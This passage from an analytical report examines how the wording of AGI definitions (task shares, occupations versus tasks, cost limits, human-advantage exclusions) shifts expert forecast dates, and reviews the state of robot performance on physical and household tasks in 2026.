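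The lag may also depend on when cognitive AI arrives. If it arrives early, factories and robot hardware may not be ready. For example, the lag could be eight years if cognitive AI arrives in 2030 but only two if it arrives in 2036. Robots would be ready in 2038 in both cases, so faster progress on cognitive AI would not make them arrive sooner.

### "Most", "90% of" and "every"

So far a system has had to meet every requirement. Many definitions ask for only a share of a long list of tasks. Here is a short list with invented dates for when AI could do each task as well as a competent person:

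| Task | Assumed year |
|---|---|
| Write software | 2026 |
| Draft a contract | 2027 |
| Keep a company's accounts | 2027 |
| Teach a course online | 2028 |
| Run an advertising campaign | 2029 |
| Drive a lorry | 2031 |
| Pack boxes in a warehouse | 2032 |
| Cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | 2035 |
| Repair a boiler | 2039 |
| Bathe a frail patient | 2048 |

If every task counts equally, AI can do "most" of them in 2031, when it masters the sixth. It can do 90% of them in 2039 and all of them in 2048. In general, if a definition requires k tasks out of n, AI meets it on the kth earliest date on the list. If the definition requires every task, k equals n, and AI meets it on the latest date.

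The word "every" makes the date depend entirely on the slowest task. If the date for bathing a patient were 2070 instead of 2048, the date for "every" would be 22 years later, and the dates for "90%" and "most" would not change. On a short list, a 90% threshold gives less protection against slow tasks than it seems to. Adding an eleventh task, calming a frightened toddler, with a date of 2055 would raise the 90% threshold from nine tasks to ten, since nine out of 11 is only 82%, and move its date from 2039 to 2048. "Most" would still mean six tasks, and its date would remain 2031.

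Adding an easy task can even make the date earlier. If the eleventh task is instead translating a letter, which AI could do by 2025, then AI can do most of the list in 2029, two years earlier than before. An extra requirement can never make AGI come sooner if a system must meet every requirement, but it can if the system must meet only a share of them.

A definition that requires machines to do every task may also never be met. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models an economy in which technology automates ever more complex tasks. If task complexity has an upper limit, machines can do every task within a finite time. Without a limit, there may always be harder tasks left, even after machines can do 90% or 99% of tasks. Wages in the model stay high only up to a certain level of automation. Beyond it, human labour is no longer scarce, although some tasks still require people. A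 forecaster who cares about wages may therefore have little use for the date at which machines can do every task.

Some definitions combine the two kinds of threshold. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Its definition of AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation.

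If there were 100 such occupations with ten tasks each, a system that could do nine tasks in every occupation would pass with 900 of the 1,000 tasks, while a system that could do every task in 99 occupations but only eight in the last would fail with 998. Difficulty automating a single desk job could therefore delay AGI under this definition, but problems with plumbing or nursing robots would not, however severe.

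### A demonstration, a product and a cost limit

The dates above also depend on whether "arrive" means that a system exists, is on sale or is in wide use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, adds a later stage, when AI measurably affects things such as productivity and jobs.

The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster, as ChatGPT did when it gained 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

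A cost limit adds a further date. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a laboratory first demonstrates a robot carer in 2032, at 40 times the cost of a human carer. It goes on sale in 2034, and its cost halves every two years. The time it takes to reach a limit is

years = h × log₂(c ÷ m)

where h is the halving time, c is the starting cost and m is the limit, both as multiples of the cost of human labour. For a limit of five times the human cost, this gives 2 × log₂(8) = 6 years, so the robot meets it in 2038. To match the human cost it needs almost 11 years, until about 2043. The same machine therefore has four dates:

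- single demonstration: 2032
- product on sale: 2034
- product at no more than five times the human cost: 2038
- product as cheap as a person: about 2043

The expert panel's definition contains the third of these conditions. It requires a commercially available system whose inference cost, the cost of running the model, is at most five times that of equivalent human labour. This clause works for desk jobs, but if someone extended the definition to robots without changing it, it would leave out the price of the machine and its repairs.

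Full automation of labour (FAOL) has a stricter cost limit but doesn't require anything to be on sale. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines FAOL as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Neither definition is harder to meet in every respect, so we can't tell from the formulas alone which should have the later date.

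### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formulas work only if each requirement has a definite date of arrival, which vague terms do not supply. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 70% chance of being able to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen by 2035, and a 20% chance of being able to do any household job by then. If a question asks about "physical skill" and she thinks the two meanings are equally likely, she may answer 45%, which matches neither forecast. The problem is worse when people announce AGI without defining it, as the AGI Society noted of Brockman and Huang.

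Some requirements, such as that a machine really care about a patient, have a clear enough meaning but no agreed test. Forecasting platforms have to replace such a requirement with something they can check, or drop it. Sarma and colleagues argue that these testable criteria narrow the target, and that this probably makes the platforms' AGI dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. Care requirements are especially susceptible to this narrowing, because it is much easier to score a machine's written replies to a distressed person than to judge how well it looks after that person for a year.

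The expert panel asks when more than half of its members will agree that AGI exists. This gives a clear way to settle the question, but the members might agree before any system meets the criteria, or years after one does. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it happens by then, a median year of 2050. A forecaster with those views gives only a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (half of 80%), so her overall median is later than 2050.

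Finally, respondents may react to a milestone's label rather than its definition. *Thousands of AI Authors* asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time, but respondents put FAOL more than sixty years later. Perhaps they thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They may also have imagined employers adopting the machines, although the question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues make that second mistake when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment.

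The HLMI questions also included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which the FAOL questions did not. Only the FAOL questions came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver. Nobody knows how much of the sixty-year gap comes from physical work, so the gap is not an estimate of the robot lag.

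## What surveys of experts show when the question includes physical work

### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked people who publish in the main AI conferences when machines will match humans. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The headline of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

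One of the experts' forecasts already looks far too late. AI Impacts asked when AI would solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, the same month the survey results came out, although Todd cautions that formal validation could take several years.

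The surveys therefore record what researchers used to believe. This is especially true of the autumn 2023 survey, but its questions show most clearly how the wording of a definition affects the forecast date. AI Impacts wrote to more than 20,000 people who had published peer-reviewed work in the previous year at any of five AI conferences or in one journal. About 15% took part, giving 2,778 respondents, compared with 738 in 2022 and 352 in 2016. None of the six venues specialises in robotics.

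AI Impacts asked some participants about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked others about full automation of labor (FAOL), which requires the same for every occupation. Both definitions depend on what machines can do, whether or not employers want to use them.

Half the participants estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half estimated the probability that it would arrive within each of three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which need not be the date a typical respondent would give.

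| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI), 1,714 respondents | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation (FAOL), 774 respondents | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The distant dates changed much more than the near ones. In 14 months, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. The dates for 32 narrower tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both years moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

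### Why the 69-year gap says little about robots

The definitions behind the 2047 and 2116 dates both include physical work. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, stresses that HLMI, the subject of the 2047 date, covers all tasks and not only the intellectual ones. The 2116 date is for automating all occupations, including plumbing, so a machine that cannot fit a pipe fails both definitions. The 69-year gap therefore reflects the effect of asking about occupations instead of tasks, together with smaller differences in how AI Impacts introduced the two questions, rather than the effect of adding physical work.

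*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the gap also appears in the individual answers to the 2023 survey, so curve-fitting does not explain it either. Participants asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Participants asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. AI Impacts assigned questions at random, so the participants asked about FAOL were presumably no more sceptical about AI than those asked about HLMI.

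Respondents may still have pictured physical work only when they read the word "occupation", a possibility that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* raises. If that were the main cause, they should have expected manual jobs to be automated last. Just before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners and technicians with 56, management with 49, and the arts, entertainment and media with 39. The manual trades were not in the top five, although healthcare practitioners include surgeons and nurses, who need their hands for their work.

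This evidence has a weakness. AI researchers know their own work best and had just answered a question about when AI would replace them, so they may have overrated the difficulty of that work or not considered jobs like roofing. Even so, judging by their answers, robotics doesn't seem to be the reason they put FAOL in 2116.

The gap also shrank too fast for robots to be a good explanation, from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 years in the 2023 one. To explain the drop, researchers would have had to become much more hopeful about robots in 14 months while hardly changing their minds about specific tasks.

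Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two ways of asking the same question, so he pools the answers. He weights the two equally, uses medians instead of averages, and gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. His main reason for pooling is that people otherwise quote whichever date they prefer. Among seven academic articles that cited either result from the 2023 survey, six gave only the earlier HLMI date and one gave both.

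Pooling prevents selective quotation, but the 2073 date doesn't show what physical work adds, because both sets of pooled answers include physical work. The single date also doesn't show how widely opinions varied. For full automation by 2048, the middle half of the respondents gave chances from 1% to 60%. When asked about FAOL by 2100, one large group thought it almost impossible and another thought it almost certain, so hardly anyone held the view that the aggregate date of 2116 suggests. A few people gave such extreme answers that the mean time to a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

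### What researchers expected of particular tasks

The 2023 survey also included questions about 39 tasks, and these are relevant to the difference between mental and physical work. Each participant answered questions about roughly four tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, if it chose to.

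Most of the tasks had even odds of becoming feasible within ten years. They included folding laundry, which needs a robot. They also included building a payment website from scratch and writing a song that listeners could not tell from a famous singer's new work, both of which had at least even odds by 2028. Six tasks took longer:

| Task | Kind of work | Years to a 50% chance | Approximate date |
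|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | Mental | 12 | 2035 |
| Replicate a good machine-learning paper | Mental | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | Physical | 17 | 2040 |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | Mental | 19 | 2042 |
| Prove theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish | Mental | 22 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | Mental | 27 | 2050 |

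The one physical task in the table, wiring a house, falls in the middle. In 2023, researchers thought a robot would probably do this before a program did publishable mathematics. Their answers imply a robot lag of minus five years if the test of cognitive ability is mathematical research, and at least 12 years if it is building a payment website. The survey therefore supports a long lag or none, depending on which mental task is used for comparison.

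The list contains too few physical tasks to represent physical work in general. A new home is also a relatively easy place for a robot to do electrical work, since nobody lives there yet and the walls may still be open. Respondents would presumably have given a later date for rewiring an occupied house, where a robot might have to work around residents and pets with no record of where the old cables run.

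The table raises another problem for the headline figures. All six dates fall between 2035 and 2050, and FAOL comes 66 years after the last of them, so whatever respondents expected to delay it is not in the table. Part of the gap is reasonable, because a labour market contains many thousands of tasks and the last will be automated later than a typical one. But HLMI also requires every task, and its date of 2047 is three years earlier than the date for solving a long-standing mathematics problem. Different people probably answered the two questions without anyone comparing them, although the order could be defended on the grounds that most human workers never solve such problems either, so a machine need not solve them to beat human workers.

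### The instruction to ignore human advantages

Both definitions include an instruction to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a member of a jury. A machine might be barred from a jury even if it weighed evidence better than any juror. The instruction, which matters a great deal for care, is meant to stop a technical forecast from depending on jobs that law or custom reserves for people.

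In care work, it is much harder to tell which aspects to ignore. A nurse on a night shift might turn a patient to prevent bedsores, notice that his breathing has changed, and then sit with him because he is frightened. The first two tasks don't require a human, so a machine must be able to do both to meet the definition. Whether sitting with him counts depends on why it calms him. If he is calmed by a steady voice and the right words, a machine could in principle supply them, so they stay in the definition. If he is calmed by knowing that another person has chosen to stay with him, being human is itself the advantage, and the respondent should leave that aspect out.

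Two researchers who agree about the future of robots could therefore give different dates because they disagree about what comforts a sick person. AI Impacts gave no guidance beyond the jury example. The instruction excludes only aspects of tasks, so nursing as a whole still counts. But HLMI could be considered achieved even if machines cannot provide the part of nursing that many people mean by care.

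Leaving out an aspect of a task can only make the date for "every task" earlier or leave it unchanged. A forecaster who thinks that AGI should include caring for people in the full sense should therefore treat 2047 as too early for her definition, even if she agrees with the respondents about everything else. She can't work out from either date how much later hers should be.

### LEAP's definition, which leaves physical work out

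The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) leaves physical work out of its definition of AGI. Its members, who include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, answer new questions every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

The experts gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement does come by then, they gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and on the same assumption their median was slightly earlier, at 2047.

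Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 0.8, to allow for the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century, gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in 2057 or 2058, so 2050 is about seven years too early as the year by which these experts think AGI is more likely than not. The superforecasters' overall chance is 40% by 2047.

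The conversion is only approximate, because multiplying two group medians doesn't necessarily give the median of what the individuals believe. In a hypothetical panel of three, the first member gives AGI a 50% chance of coming before 2100 and, if it comes by then, a 50% chance of coming by 2050. The second gives 80% and 90%, and the third gives 95% and 20%. The two medians are 80% and 50%, with a product of 40%. But the members' own probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 72% and 19%, with a median of 25%. An exact figure would require multiplying each member's answers before taking the median.

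Even with that uncertainty, LEAP's result looks strange next to the AI Impacts figures. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, and reaches even odds in 2047. LEAP's AGI requires only 90% of non-physical tasks, but reaches even odds about ten years later. Adding a requirement can't make a consistent forecaster's date earlier, so the difference between the two dates doesn't measure the effect of including physical work.

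The two questions differ in several other ways that could account for the reversal. LEAP requires that a system be on sale and that a majority of the panel agree it qualifies, while HLMI requires only that machines could do the work. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. The respondents also differ, since LEAP includes many who don't do AI research. The timing should have worked against the reversal, because LEAP asked its question two and a half years after AI Impacts did, when the models were far stronger and forecasters had generally been moving their dates earlier.

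Comparing different panels therefore can't isolate the effect of a single requirement. LEAP is better placed than most panels to make this comparison, because it has also run a wave on robotics and mostly the same people answer each wave. Comparing panelists' robotics forecasts with their own forecasts for non-physical AGI would remove the difference in population. The wording could still differ, so a robotics milestone would need the same conditions on cost, availability and quality as the AGI question before anyone could subtract one date from the other.

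### Can these forecasts measure a requirement at all?

A sceptic could say that the answers are too sensitive to wording to be worth comparing. In the 2023 survey, participants asked for years put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put them 34 years away, although the machines described were the same. A difference in the form of the answer could easily hide any effect of physical work smaller than 17 years.

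The effect also appeared outside HLMI, in a question about when the job of retail salesperson would be fully automated. Adamczewski finds that the median participant who was given the year 2043 put the chance of full automation by then at 50%. Among participants who were instead given the 50% chance and asked for the year, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. AI Impacts gives the two forms equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. That is reasonable for a headline figure, but the experts' answers still depend on how the question is asked.

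Readers can also misunderstand what a panel has forecast. *Introducing LEAP* summarised an early result as the average expert giving a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finds new cures for cancer and outdoes any human software engineer. A critic replied that the summary had seriously misreported the answers. The dispute was over whether 23% was the probability of the scenario or the share of panelists whom the experts expected to choose it in 2030 as the best description of events. These can be very different, since a forecaster who is sure that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid. The eighth wave's AGI question is similarly about what a majority of panelists will agree on, but there the panelists did give a probability.

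The most serious objection concerns the forecasts' accuracy. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened and found that nearly everyone had underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. Most panelists predicted less, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average forecast. AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

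Another group of forecasters had made the same mistake a year earlier. For AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people answered questions between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model within weeks of the survey opening. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's score of 24% on FrontierMath was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement.

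Forecasts were least accurate on AI benchmark scores and more accurate on how fast the rest of the world would change in response. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, a much smaller miss than those on the benchmarks. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output so far. Todd thinks superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

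Forecasters have started to adjust their predictions. In its eighth wave, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey began, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before it closed. By then, the superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts about longer tasks. They expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at that reliability by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030.

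A rough check using the table of tasks suggests that the dates in these surveys are not all too late by the same amount. In 2023, researchers expected AI to produce publishable mathematics in 22 years, but it was doing so within about three. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. If researchers had been wrong about house wiring in the same proportion, robots would have been ready to wire new homes by early 2026, but they were not. The wiring forecast was therefore less pessimistic relative to events than the mathematics forecast, although it may still turn out to be too late.

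The researchers' answers put wiring in 2040, five years before mathematics. If we move mathematics to its actual date of 2026 and leave wiring at 2040, wiring comes 14 years after mathematics. The 14 years is only an illustration, because the 2040 date could be wrong in either direction. But if experts underestimate mental progress more than physical progress, as these two tasks suggest, correcting their errors makes the cognitive date earlier and lengthens the lag between cognitive and physical work. Making every survey date ten years earlier would leave that lag unchanged.

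### A survey that would isolate the effect

A better survey would give people from the same population definitions that differ in one respect only. Each person would receive a single version, chosen at random, from a set such as this:

- Version A: machines can do every task that people do at a computer.
- Version B: machines can do all of that and every physical task except looking after people.
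- Version C: machines can do all of that and hands-on care as well.
- Version D: the same as C, but without the instruction to ignore human advantages.
- Version E: the same as C, but with "occupation" wherever C has "task".

The difference between versions A and B would measure the effect of physical work on the date, and the difference between B and C would measure the effect of hands-on care. Comparing C with D would show how much of care the human-advantage instruction had removed, and comparing C with E would show how much of the old gap between HLMI and FAOL came from a single word. Versions A to C should include the same human-advantage instruction, and all five should have the same cost limit, assumption about scientific disruption and preceding questions. Everyone should also answer in the same form, because mixing years with probabilities would bring back a difference of up to 17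 years.

The survey would need to be large because individual answers vary widely. Among participants who gave a year for even odds of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away. Suppose answers to the new questions were equally spread out and their logarithms roughly followed a bell curve. If two versions had medians of around 20 years, 400 people per version would be enough to measure the difference between those medians to within about three or four years. Five versions would take 2,000 people, fewer than AI Impacts recruited in 2023. A lag of one or two years would still be too small to detect.

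After giving a first answer, each person could see the next harder definition and forecast that too. This would reveal anyone who gave a harder definition an earlier date, and let them correct it. The first answers should still be the main result, because people who see two definitions side by side may feel they ought to give different dates.

The follow-up could also measure the lag directly by asking participants when version B would follow if version A came true in 2030, and then when it would follow if A came true in 2040. If factories and robot hardware would not be ready for cognitive AI that arrived early, the lag should be longer in the 2030 case. AI researchers may not be the best people to judge this, so the sample should include a separate group of roboticists and, for version C, nurses and childcare workers, who know which parts of their jobs are hardest to hand over.

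## How well robots perform physical tasks in 2026

Folding laundry, one of the few physical tasks in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, is now partly automated. Robots fold towels in commercial laundries, though more slowly than people. They can't yet assemble flat-pack furniture, and when a humanoid robot cleans a stranger's home, a person is usually controlling it remotely.

### From a camera image to a movement

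Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed. More adaptable robots run on robot foundation models, which developers train on broad data before adapting them to particular tasks. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe one that the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developers start with a model that already links images to language. For π0.7 this is Google's Gemma 3, which has four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).
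2. They train it further on records of behaviour. Many records come from a person steering a robot through a chore, and pair what the cameras saw with the movements that followed. π0.7 also learned from web data, from video filmed by people doing tasks themselves, and from attempts by earlier models, including failures. Labels give the speed and quality of each attempt and mark any mistakes, so the model can learn from a clumsy attempt without imitating it.
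3. For a hard task, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it on examples of that task alone.
4. The finished model controls the robot. One component breaks "clean the kitchen" into steps such as opening the fridge, and another generates a picture of how the scene should look after each step. The main model combines these with recent camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and produces a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out part of the sequence, looks again and repeats the process.

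During training, the developers adjust the parameters to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over all the records:

log P(movements over the next H steps, given observations over the last T steps and the context)

The context contains the instructions and the labels. Training makes the recorded movements more probable in the situations where they occurred. It must not simply average them, because if half the demonstrations go around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average movement hits the cup. π0.7 avoids this with a component that starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a single movement.

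In *Helix*, Figure, another Californian company, describes a slow system that handles goals and a fast one that sends movement commands 200 times a second. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a further layer for balance, trained in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. The fast system now uses cameras in the head and palms and touch sensors in the fingertips, and controls every joint, including those in the fingers.

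Training a robot model broadly before fine-tuning it seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned general model with models trained for single tasks in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The general model did at least as well on nearly every task, according to Epoch AI.

### Epoch AI's assessment in early 2026

The Toyota comparison appears in a review of 14 tasks that Epoch AI published in early 2026. Epoch chose tasks that matter economically, use skills that other tasks share, and have enough public evidence to judge. For each one it considered the best robot of any shape, and looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer, a robot's ability to do a learned task with new objects or in new places without retraining. It excluded robots that follow a script or have a human operator. It then assigned each task to one of five stages:

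- Early research: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have most of the required abilities and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, in a few places or under restrictions.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, safely and at a proven profit or saving.

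| Task | Stage | Success | Speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place warehouse items | Production | Over 99% | Close to human | Thousands of objects, in a fixed setting |
| Inspect things underwater | Production | Probably well over 99% | Not compared | Works in uncontrolled water |
| Deliver food | Pilot | High, but some robots get stuck | About 7 km/h on wheels | Small zones in a few cities |
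| Carry a person through a building | Pilot | Not measured | 3–4 km/h for similar robots | Mostly mapped buildings |
| Sort packages | Validated in lab | 95% | 4 times slower | Not shown |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts, 75% for jeans | 5 to 10 times slower | New home, 50 new items |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at first try | Slow | New homes and objects |
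| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Parts of the task only | Up to 4 times slower or more | Some new homes |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits | Parts of the task only | About 10 times slower | Not shown |
| Water plants | Significant limits | Spills water | Up to 2 times slower | Not shown |
| Insert small objects | Significant limits | 83% for lacing a shoe | 3 to 5 times slower | Not shown |
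| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Not attempted | 27 seconds per plug on open ports | Not shown |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Single skills only | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | Not shown |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | Fragments only | Not measured | Not shown |

Most of these figures come from the robots' makers, and the warehouse figure is an estimate from interviews with roboticists. The table also leaves out jobs that hardly anyone has tried to automate, such as roofing, because there is too little public evidence about them. It therefore probably overstates how well robots perform physical work as a whole.

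The stages also depend on how Epoch worded each task. Its cooking task includes a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and the robot must then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Robots had already made a peanut butter sandwich and an omelette, so a task that required only one dish would probably have reached a later stage. In the closest attempt at assembling furniture, a robot at Berkeley held planks in place while a person drove all the screws.

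Difficulty transferring skills to new settings limited robots more than slowness did, especially in homes. A robot that takes half an hour to fold the washing still saves its owner time, and one in a factory can work 20 hours a day. But a household buys new pans and moves the sofa, whereas a warehouse can keep its shelves and lighting the same for years. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) had already called generalisation a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity.

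Robots are better at navigation than at handling objects because navigation tolerates small errors. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for.

### Results from the second half of 2026

In September 2026 Figure tested whether its robots could do chores in unfamiliar homes. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots running a new model, Helix 2.5, to tidy the living room, make the bed and fold towels. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robots had learned these three chores elsewhere, but the company had collected no data in the test homes and had not trained the robots on the toys, towels or bedding there. Figure gave no credit for partial success. For example, the robot had to put away all of 13 to 15 toys, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety.

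Figure's robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%) in a blind evaluation on three chores, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Their model had first learned from Index, Figure's large collection of data on human behaviour. A second model with the same design and the same training on the chores, but without Index, succeeded only 9% of the time. No test chore made up more than 1.9% of Index, so the gain came mostly from data on people doing other things.

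With 420 trials, chance could move the result by about five percentage points in either direction, and by more if some homes were much harder than others. The strict scoring also understates the robot's skill by a fair amount. A robot that handled each of 14 toys correctly 96% of the time would clear the whole room in only 56% of attempts. But an owner wants the whole job done, and if the three chores were equally difficult and their outcomes independent, a robot with a 56% success rate would complete all three in about 18% of homes.

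The robots were also slow. In one video, folding four towels took more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). The same report describes a robot that missed a toy, changed its angle and tried again without help. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) concludes that a substantial gap remains between such demonstrations and dependable housework.

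Scores are lower still on RoboDojo-Sim, a shared benchmark that tests robot models in simulation. The leading model had an average success rate of about 36% at the start of December, ahead of entries from Nvidia and OpenAI, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). The tasks differ from Figure's, so the lower score doesn't mean that robots do worse in simulation than in real homes.

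Success rates are far higher when the task and setting stay the same. The French company Gobano had a purpose-built robot fold white towels from a heap during an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. The company says the robot succeeded 99.5% of the time at 68% of a human worker's pace (DeGeurin, 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels*), so it did about as much in 18 hours as a person would in 12.

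In June the Chinese firm AGIBOT livestreamed its robots for six days carrying out more than 64,000 manufacturing tasks with a success rate of 99.99%, or about six failures. Yao Maoqing, one of its founders, said the preparation had taken a month of eight-hour sessions in the middle of the night (Ang, 2026, *Humanoids will have their 'GPT-3.5' moment within 5 years*). A household robot can't rehearse every chore for a month, so the preparation matters as much as the success rate.

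Preparing robots for new tasks is getting easier. In October, Physical Intelligence let outside companies fine-tune its models on their own robots. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes one firm whose robot learned to smooth the rough edges of metal parts after four days of work, and another whose driverless wheel loader fills dump trucks on a commercial site in Utah. All the companies repeated the same cycle of collecting demonstrations, training the model, testing it, and using its failures to decide what to demonstrate next.

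### Robots in real homes, and who steers them

Robots have started to clean homes for money, but mostly under human control. In July 2026 the San Francisco company Tau Robotics announced a pilot for 1,000 households. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* lists vacuuming, wiping counters and taking out the trash among the chores, and puts the cost of building each robot at $50,000. At the original price of $30 an hour, a robot would need almost 1,700 paid hours to cover that cost, not counting the human operator's wages.

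Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reported in December that each of Tau's robots has a human operator, who works from a central location with some help from AI. A reporter from MIT Technology Review booked the service, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the visits. On the first, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. The second went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Tau had done only a couple of hundred cleanings by then. Its co-founder said the robot could already vacuum and mop without human help, but still had to copy a person's motions to make beds and fold laundry.

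The best-known home robot, Neo from the company 1X, also relies on people. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) expected the first American homes to receive it in late 2026, with human operators controlling it at first. Loki Robotics, which cleans offices and campuses, told Epoch that its robots had worked eight-hour shifts for over six months, but people had to take over in many unusual situations.

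Public demonstrations can be equally misleading. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, said in Dunya News' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* that most humanoids people see are remotely controlled or limited to very specific routes and chores.

These services show that people will pay for a slow robot, and the companies use the recordings to train later models. A person still does much of the work, so the services are not evidence that AI meets a physical requirement.

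### How close robots are to passing the coffee test

No robot seems to have passed Wozniak's coffee test in public, in a house it had never seen and without human help. The model π0.7 probably comes closest. Ai and colleagues report that, without fine-tuning, it can work an espresso machine just as well as earlier models specialised for the task. It can also follow varied instructions in kitchens it has never seen.

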